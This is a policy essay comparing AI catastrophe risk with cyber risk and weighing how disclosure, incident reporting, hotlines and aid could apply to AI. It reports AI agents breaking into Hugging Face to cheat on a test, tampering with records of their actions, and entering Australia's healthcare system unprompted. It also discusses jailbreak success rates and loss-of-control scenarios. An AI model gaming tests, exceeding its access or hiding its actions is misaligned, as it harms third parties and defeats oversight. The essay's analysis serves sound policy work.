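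Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several reference classes to estimate the chance of extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. Asking experts doesn't settle the matter either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record of forecasting other events. But a good record doesn't help much with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to expose a forecaster who was accurate about everything else but never gave a probability below 1 percent.

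Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at people who think the risk is high, but it also undermines the sceptics' analogy. If nothing in the past resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough to predict one, then years without a cyber catastrophe can't show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government must justify its restrictions to the people they burden, so it shouldn't impose them without a reliable estimate. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on open-weight models, which would place a heavy burden on many people, but it is less convincing against lighter measures, such as requiring developers to report accidents.

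### Whether an AI catastrophe would resemble a cyber one

Lewis attributes the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks mainly to restraint by the governments capable of them, which fear that the United States might identify them and retaliate massively. This explanation doesn't apply to an AI system that no person has ordered to attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and no threat of retaliation would have stopped them. A government can threaten an AI system's developer, but OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack while it was happening.

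An AI agent can carry out many of the steps that lead to a catastrophe without aiming for one. This weakens the sceptics' best reply, which is that a catastrophe rarely happens by accident. By Lewis's account, an attacker has to plan, find weaknesses, acquire tools and probably hit several targets at once, and a program that goes wrong would be unlikely to do all of that. But the Hugging Face agents did search for weaknesses, build tools and work together to get a better score.

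AI could also help attackers who were never afraid of retaliation. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, begins with an imaginary day in 2030 when the power fails, the banks stop working and hospital ventilators are about to shut off. The scene would have fit Panetta's warnings in 2012. Faulhaber thinks terrorists or even individuals might be able to cause it. Lewis complained in 2020 that people had been predicting such attacks every year for more than a decade, always two or three years ahead. But Faulhaber has new evidence. Claude Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks in hacking exercises run by Britain's AISI. If a lack of skill held terrorists back, that obstacle is shrinking. They would still need access to such a model and a target whose failure would do lasting damage.

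Cyberattacks rarely cause lasting damage. Lewis compares them with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, when planners expected civilian morale and industrial production to collapse. Instead, resistance hardened and factories went back to work. People can repair the damage from a cyberattack because they remain in control of the repairs. Repair might not be possible after a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off.

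In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who want to halt frontier AI development, contrast it with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them, and later crews reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers don't understand their models this well, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. If the model were a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers would not get a second attempt.

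Marcus replies that nobody has explained convincingly how such a system would kill every human. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, and says that people who predict a war against them know little about how wars work. Survivors could presumably repair a great deal. His argument is a strong objection to confident predictions of extinction, but a catastrophe could be irreversible without killing everyone. Irreversibility is a reason to take precautions at a lower probability than for a blackout, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

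Rapid growth in AI capabilities is a separate problem for the analogy. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five years. There is a 41 percent chance that the first 35 years will pass without the disaster, but the risk in the following year is 12.8 percent, almost five times the estimate from Laplace's rule. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a long quiet period can precede a high risk.

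The sceptics can point out that cyber risk didn't stay constant either. Since 1991 billions of people have gone online, companies have connected power stations and hospitals to networks, and dozens of governments have trained hackers. The catastrophe still didn't come, partly because defenders improved too. Johansmeyer quotes the chief technology officer of US Army Cyber Command, who expects AI to shift the advantage from attackers towards defenders. That may be right for hacking, since a model that finds a flaw can help to repair it. No obvious equivalent defence exists against a system that its developer can't control, although developers do use AI to monitor other AI.

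Finally, a warning may look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, engineers around the world repaired software that stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. The repairs probably prevented some failures, but countries that did much less also had few serious problems, so some of the work may have been unnecessary.

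Precautions probably had some effect in cyber security too. Lewis notes that many electricity companies have made it a priority. But precautions can't explain why nobody poisoned a city through a water plant that still used its default password. A sceptic can also fairly object that, after any failed prediction, people can claim that precautions prevented the harm. That claim is worth something only if they can compare places that took precautions with places that didn't.

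One such comparison should soon be possible for AI. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could repair flaws first, and no hacking catastrophe followed. Withholding the model may have prevented one, or it may have been unnecessary. Once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, attacks on systems that are still unrepaired should give some idea of which explanation is right.

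### The incidents of 2026

Amodei has written that recent evidence of AI's power and risks is now "undeniable", and his main example is what Mythos Preview revealed about cyber security. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several other incidents that received much less attention:

- Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. AI did about 75 percent of the work.
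- Claude also helped attackers break into the third-largest municipal water utility in Mexico. They had shown no interest in the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude identified it as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The attempt to reach it failed.
- On 1 July the security company Sysdig reported on JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware operation in which AI carried out the attack from start to finish.

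Another case became public in September. According to Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's healthcare system in June without anyone telling them to, and nearly reached private medical records. OpenAI didn't discover the break-in until August.

These cases weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Johansmeyer wrote in 2025 that people used words like "could" because there was too little experience of AI in hacking. There is now plenty of that experience. People had warned that agents might escape a test and attack a stranger's computers, and this has since happened more than once.

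But the incidents don't confirm the rest of the warning. None of them is known to have killed anyone or caused a lasting loss of control, although JadePuffer was still at large in August. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) describes three interpretations of the Hugging Face attack. Some people admired how capable the models were, some saw it as proof that superintelligence would be dangerous, and many security specialists blamed OpenAI's carelessness. Klonick, who takes the third view, concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but argues that OpenAI disabled safeguards and set up its test environment badly, then described the result in a way that advertised its product.

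The attack should change people's minds only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Suppose an incident like this had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if the people warning of catastrophe are right, and a 45 percent chance if they are wrong and some companies are merely careless. Someone who previously gave the first view a 10 percent chance should now give it about 18 percent. That is a real change, but the sceptics' view is still much more likely. Someone who thought carelessness alone would almost certainly have led to such an incident should hardly change their estimate.

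Extrapolating from small incidents to a large one is also hard. Astronomers can do it for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable model exists for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who disagree with them about much else, make a similar point in *Will there be warning shots?* when they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Both a run of minor accidents and the absence of a medium-sized disaster are therefore weak evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming.

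Yudkowsky and Soares also expected early incidents to be ambiguous and the public to shrug. That forecast was good until July. But after the Hugging Face attack, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) urged policymakers to take the case seriously. Digital Spirits suggests that this incident drew attention partly because OpenAI itself stressed its importance, whereas Anthropic had mentioned an earlier escape by Mythos only deep inside a 244-page document.

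Klonick wants governments to require incident reports, outside audits of test environments and security standards for developers' internal tests, and to make developers liable for harm to others. People who expect a catastrophe and people who think OpenAI was simply careless could both support all of these measures, but they would still disagree about whether to stop training more capable models.

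### Shared fear as a reason to negotiate

Fear of catastrophe has helped hostile governments reach agreements, though it may also distort policy, as sceptics say. Writing for RUSI, Lewis argues that the UN cyber talks stayed weak mainly because cyberattacks pose no existential threat. Lewis had already said in *Rethinking Cybersecurity* (2018) that the absence of such a threat gives governments and companies less reason to improve their defences than people assume.

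He contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The following year, they set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists later arms control agreements on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, biological weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space. The two navies also agreed in 1972 on how to avoid dangerous incidents at sea.

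A shared fear can help even a voluntary agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states limit exports of missile technology, is as voluntary as the cyber norms and has no inspectors. Its members use their own intelligence to watch for breaches and share what they find. Lewis says they have rarely broken the rules, because they see the danger the same way. This suggests that making the cyber norms binding would have achieved little while the main cyber powers still saw more to gain than to fear from their operations.

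The weak result of the cyber talks may be a poor forecast for AI if AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Otherwise, AI talks may also end with general principles and a directory of contacts. Lewis's views imply the second outcome, since he considers the existential threat from AI imaginary. But governments negotiate based on what they believe about the threat, so the worst case is a real danger that one or both sides dismiss.

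Leaders are at least paying more attention to AI than they did to cyber norms. Heads of state have mostly deplored cyberattacks in speeches without proposing anything specific. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. But on AI, the meeting produced only a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

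One reason is that the two governments fear different things. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", so he has a strong reason to fear losing the race. China worries about international security and threats to the Communist Party's rule. According to Kennedy, the Chinese regard American warnings of extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei made that easier to believe by coupling his latest warning with a request that Trump keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Even if his warning is sincere, that request can keep it from creating a shared fear, because it seeks an advantage over China.

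The developers have not filled the gap. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development, but the Center for American Progress noted before the September meeting that the company had not begun a formal pause. The Center thought important groups might not join any slowdown until Washington or Beijing showed interest.

Nuclear history also shows that a well-founded fear may not be enough to make governments reach agreements or keep them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it took the Cuban missile crisis, 13 years later, to push it and the United States into sustained talks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts how New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The war in Ukraine and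 American concern about China's growing arsenal were among the main obstacles. The governments had come to worry more about falling behind, though nuclear weapons were no less deadly.

The United States and China may be able to reach a limited agreement based on a risk less severe than extinction. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked in Kennedy's article what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Both have reason to want one, even if they disagree completely about whether AI could cause extinction.

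Perry World House sees another opening for agreement in the danger of combining AI with nuclear weapons, which the US and Chinese governments already recognise. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

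## Cyber practices that could work for AI

Much of cyber security depends on routine practices that don't require a treaty. Engineers report flaws to each other privately, companies report break-ins, governments keep lists of foreign contacts, and richer countries help poorer ones defend themselves. Frontier AI could use versions of all of these, though some would need major changes.

### The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint

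*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) makes the fullest case for borrowing from cyber policy. It was written for the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that holds a yearly conference on global problems, as a contribution to the AI summit in Paris that February. The work grew out of the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of voluntary principles that France launched in 2018 and that is open to governments, companies and civil society groups. Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure supported the work with money and staff. All three sell security products, so they would probably gain if governments treated AI risks as a branch of cyber security.

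People usually compare AI with aviation, chemicals or nuclear power. Rice and Lindsey Curtet prefer cyber policy because it deals with a technology that changes about as fast as AI and has similar foundations. They list as many failures of cyber policy as achievements.

| Achievements | Failures |
|---|---|
| Rival states kept talking and agreed on common principles | Talks take years and often produce only voluntary rules |
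| States accept that international law applies to cyberspace | Governments struggle to decide which threats matter most |
| Companies, academics and civil society have a growing role | Rules and standards overlap and sometimes conflict |
| Specialists from many countries work together on specific problems | Enforcement is weak and offenders rarely answer for what they did |

Calling the third an achievement looks optimistic now that states have blocked more than half of the organisations that applied to the Global Mechanism. The fourth has held up best. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 68 members, who help each other during attacks and pursue the gangs responsible. INTERPOL's cyber centre has issued more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017. These figures measure activity rather than results, but they show that cooperation continued while diplomatic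 negotiations were stalled.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest five steps for deciding whether a new AI risk needs new rules:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of existing cyber security frameworks.
2. Judge how well the measures in those frameworks deal with it.
3. Identify the gaps, and ask whether changes to the existing rules could fill them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting the old framework with the cost of creating a new one.
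5. Choose one, and plan how to carry it out.

If a gang uses AI to write convincing emails and steal passwords, fraud and hacking laws already apply, so the first two steps are straightforward. The third might show that the police need better tools or faster help from AI developers, but the answer is still to adapt existing measures.

The test works less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Existing frameworks could help the victim, but most rules about attackers assume that somebody meant to attack. Rice and Lindsey Curtet leave such cases out by covering only what they call adversarial use, which they distinguish from malfunctions and from wider effects on society. They do warn, in a short passage on agents, that harm may result from "unintended or emergent behaviors rather than deliberate intent".

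They also favoured existing rules because the experts they consulted thought AI was unlikely to change the nature of cyber risks soon. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), published 17 months later, calls AI misuse an "industrial-scale" capability. It also discusses a control problem for both attackers and defenders, because an autonomous system may do something that neither its developer nor its user expected. The 2025 blueprint is therefore more useful for dealing with crime and espionage than for dealing with accidents.

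### Reporting flaws in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use. If she publishes it at once, criminals can exploit it before anyone has a fix, but if she tells only the maker, it may ignore her. Under coordinated disclosure, she sends the maker a private report showing how to reproduce the flaw and promises not to publish the flaw for a fixed period, often 90 days. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a patch. She then publishes the details, so that users know why they should update and other programmers can avoid the mistake. If the maker does nothing, she can publish when the period ends.

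This works when reports arrive slowly enough for people to check them. AI models now find flaws much faster than that. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The models produce a list of suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

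| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first bottleneck is human checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company can't validate findings as fast as its models produce them. The second bottleneck is repair, and people disagree about how bad it is.

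Anthropic also keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked fixed had risen by 15 since September. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 suspected flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure".

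That judgment is too harsh, because the ledger's "fixed" label evidently lags behind the repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's count of 629 patches includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's earlier figure as 421, so the count rose by 208 over roughly the period in which the ledger recorded 15 patches.

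Even at the higher figure, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws. In early June the totals were 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026). Maintainers have fixed many more flaws since then, but reports have arrived faster than fixes. Many of the reports are also too recent for anyone to expect a patch yet.

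Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November, the curl project had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. Even a mistaken report takes time to check. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so most of its flaws no longer go through a private stage. The models also tend to rate flaws as too severe. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

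Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. The company explains that the old period was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Models can now help with fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

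Some outside evidence supports this. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also treats the 1,670 duplicates in the ledger as a sign of rediscovery, but they don't show that, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on a software maker that is ignoring a problem. It is much less useful when the maintainer is a volunteer with 40 unread reports, and if he misses the date, publication helps attackers. Anthropic wrote in an early update on the project that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In its new policy, it promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, and to include a suggested patch where possible. Those promises probably matter more than the length of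 the deadline.

### What counts as a fix for a model

Disclosure is harder to apply to the behaviour of a model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a version that defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design. What counts as a flaw then depends heavily on what the developer has written down. A company that describes its model as an assistant for almost any task has excluded very little, so it can answer many complaints by saying the model is working as intended.

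After fixing ordinary software, a programmer can usually rerun the original attack and see it fail. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains that AI models are different because their answers vary, so there is no clear line between an exploited model and an unexploited one. Users often can't see which version they are using, and after the developer changes something, nobody may be able to reproduce the original problem.

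Suppose a prompt gets dangerous instructions out of a model 40 percent of the time, and the developer retrains the model so that the same prompt works only 1 percent of the time. If each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A slightly different prompt may work more often, and the retraining may have made the model refuse harmless questions.

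A fix for a model therefore has to be a measured reduction in how often an attack succeeds. The person reporting the flaw would send the prompts, the model version, the settings, and how many attempts succeeded. The developer could retrain the model, filter its answers or block accounts that keep trying. Someone else, perhaps a government AI institute, would then test new variations of the prompts and publish the success rates before and after the fix. If the flaw concerned biological weapons, publishing the prompts could be dangerous even after the fix, so the details might have to stay with vetted researchers.

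A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model. Software security already has a procedure for flaws that affect several companies, in which a coordinator brings the companies together before anyone publishes the flaw. AI developers could adopt this procedure without much change, though fixes would still not reach existing copies of open-weight models.

### Incident reports and response teams

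In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a student disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department responded by paying for a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries later set up national response teams.

When a hospital reports a cyber break-in to an incident response team, it describes what happened and sends any traces the attackers left, such as the addresses of their servers. The team helps to contain the damage. It also removes the hospital's name from the report and warns other organisations that may be attacked next, so they can check their own systems for the same traces. It can also alert teams abroad through FIRST, the specialists' association that states kept out of the UN talks.

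Rice and Lindsey Curtet note that many places have moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting. AI law is moving in the same direction. The table gives the main duties as legislators passed them, although the European Commission has since proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS 2) | Organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, loss or harm | 24 hours |
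| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of the systems | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

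The AI deadlines are longer, and the reporting period can also start later. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, it starts when the supplier establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under cyber rules, a hospital with locked files has to give an early warning before it knows the cause. AI rules should also require a first report before the cause is known, because the cause is often the hardest thing to establish. The company could say in that report that it doesn't know the cause yet.

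The thresholds are a bigger problem, because a system that requires reports only after deaths misses the lessons of less harmful incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would not have met California's tests for loss of control or catastrophic harm. It might have counted as deception, since the agents tampered with records of their actions, but only if the tampering showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

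It also matters who receives the reports. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. A response team for AI would need people who can read agents' transcripts and tell other developers what to look for. Anthropic showed why such a team would be useful when, after reading about Hugging Face, it voluntarily searched its own tests and found break-ins that nobody had noticed. A national team could ask every frontier developer to run the same search within a week.

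Misuse raises a different difficulty, described in the Paris Peace Forum's 2026 paper. A model's developer sees what an attacker asks for but rarely what happens next. Security companies see the network traffic or the infected computer but usually can't tell whether AI was involved. No agreed standard exists for labelling an incident as AI-related, and a defender in the middle of an attack has no reason to care whether it is. The Forum planned to combine these partial views in a yearly index, starting in November 2026. The index could show whether AI is making attacks more damaging, which governments can't learn by counting how often attackers use it.

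### Contact points and hotlines

The UN's directory of contact points opened in May 2024. A state can list a technical contact, who deals with cyberattacks, and a diplomatic contact, who deals with their political consequences. The UN regularly sends test messages to check who responds. If a bank in country A is attacked from servers in country B, A's technical contact can send B the details and ask for help. A gets an acknowledgement and perhaps an explanation, and B may shut the servers down.

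A government can use the directory before it retaliates, though the directory can't establish the truth. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include Russia and the United States, has similar arrangements for regular consultation.

The United States and Russia also agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear crisis link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the election, after the stolen emails were public. A hotline has limited value if the government at the other end ordered the attack.

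There is reason to expect contact points, including the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents, to work better for AI accidents than for deliberate attacks, because neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. AI also creates a new danger, since a government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a malfunctioning agent. The other side would therefore need to see logs that support the explanation.

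The official who answers the call must also be able to find out what happened. She can ask her own military in a cyber crisis, but in an AI crisis she has to ask a company, which may not know yet. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Each government would need its own list of people at AI developers and cloud providers who can search the records and stop an agent at any hour.

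A hotline between diplomats may be too slow to prevent the damage from a first attack, but it is more likely to stop a retaliatory one. The Paris Peace Forum cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents in which the fastest attackers took a median of 72 minutes from getting in to removing data. It expects shorter decision times to severely strain existing confidence-building measures.

### Help for poorer states

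A country without a response team can't make much use of a warning. Donors therefore pay for training, equipment and advice, which give the recipient specialists, laws and a team that can respond when others contact it. After a ransomware gang crippled parts of Costa Rica's government in 2022, the United States gave the country $25 million to strengthen its defences. The donor benefits too, since attackers often work through badly protected computers in other countries.

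The World Bank has a trust fund for cyber security, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest expanding such funds to pay for AI-driven cyber defence. They want new AI funds to cover cyber risks too, and all these funds to coordinate their work. They also cite a UN review of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. Those 118 countries are unlikely to support rules for frontier models if the rules offer them nothing.

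For AI, training is less useful without access to good models. All the launch partners that received Claude Mythos Preview were headquartered in the United States. In July 2026 France and the Paris Peace Forum held a discussion on access to models during the Global Mechanism's first session. The United Nations announcement describes the aim as "a fair benefit-sharing of AI in cybersecurity", and says that states need to draw on the same models for their own defence.

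A model that finds security flaws can also be used for attacks, so a ministry given one might use it against journalists instead of securing its power grid. The developer could reduce this risk by running the searches itself and giving the ministry only the results for its own systems, although the ministry would then have to trust a foreign company with knowledge of its weaknesses. Poorer states could also test models in languages that developers tend to check less thoroughly than English. Developers need this testing, which makes it a better basis for cooperation than charity.

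### Small steps and the worst risks

People who favour small, practical steps can point to most of this history. States spent 17 years reaching eleven voluntary norms, while engineers and response teams handled attacks every week. Rice and Lindsey Curtet add that a broad new agreement on AI could become too rigid to keep up with the technology. They would reserve international negotiation for severe risks that existing rules can't cover even if amended. Supporters of the Paris Call were less sure. A survey of 50 of them, mostly from Europe and North America, found that respondents prioritised both expanding existing cyber forums and creating a new global forum for AI.

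The main objection is that these practices deal with routine harm. Someone has to find a flaw before it can be reported, response teams and contact points are useful once something has gone wrong, and capacity building depends on people being able to repair the damage. If a model could escape human control for good, there might be no later chance to apply the lessons. Governments could also present a directory or a reporting portal as progress and put off harder decisions about which models companies may build.

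The objection is right about the worst risks, but routine harm still matters. Ransomware has already contributed to patients' deaths, and AI agents are now breaking into strangers' computers. Better reporting would also give governments evidence they lack, and the staff who handle small incidents would know whom to call in a large one.

Some of these practices can start earlier in AI than they do in cyber security. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. A national response team could similarly collect reports of near misses from tests, such as an agent that got past a restriction but did no damage.

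None of the four practices includes the power to make a developer delay a release. A company could report a worrying test result to the right office on time and still release the model the next day.
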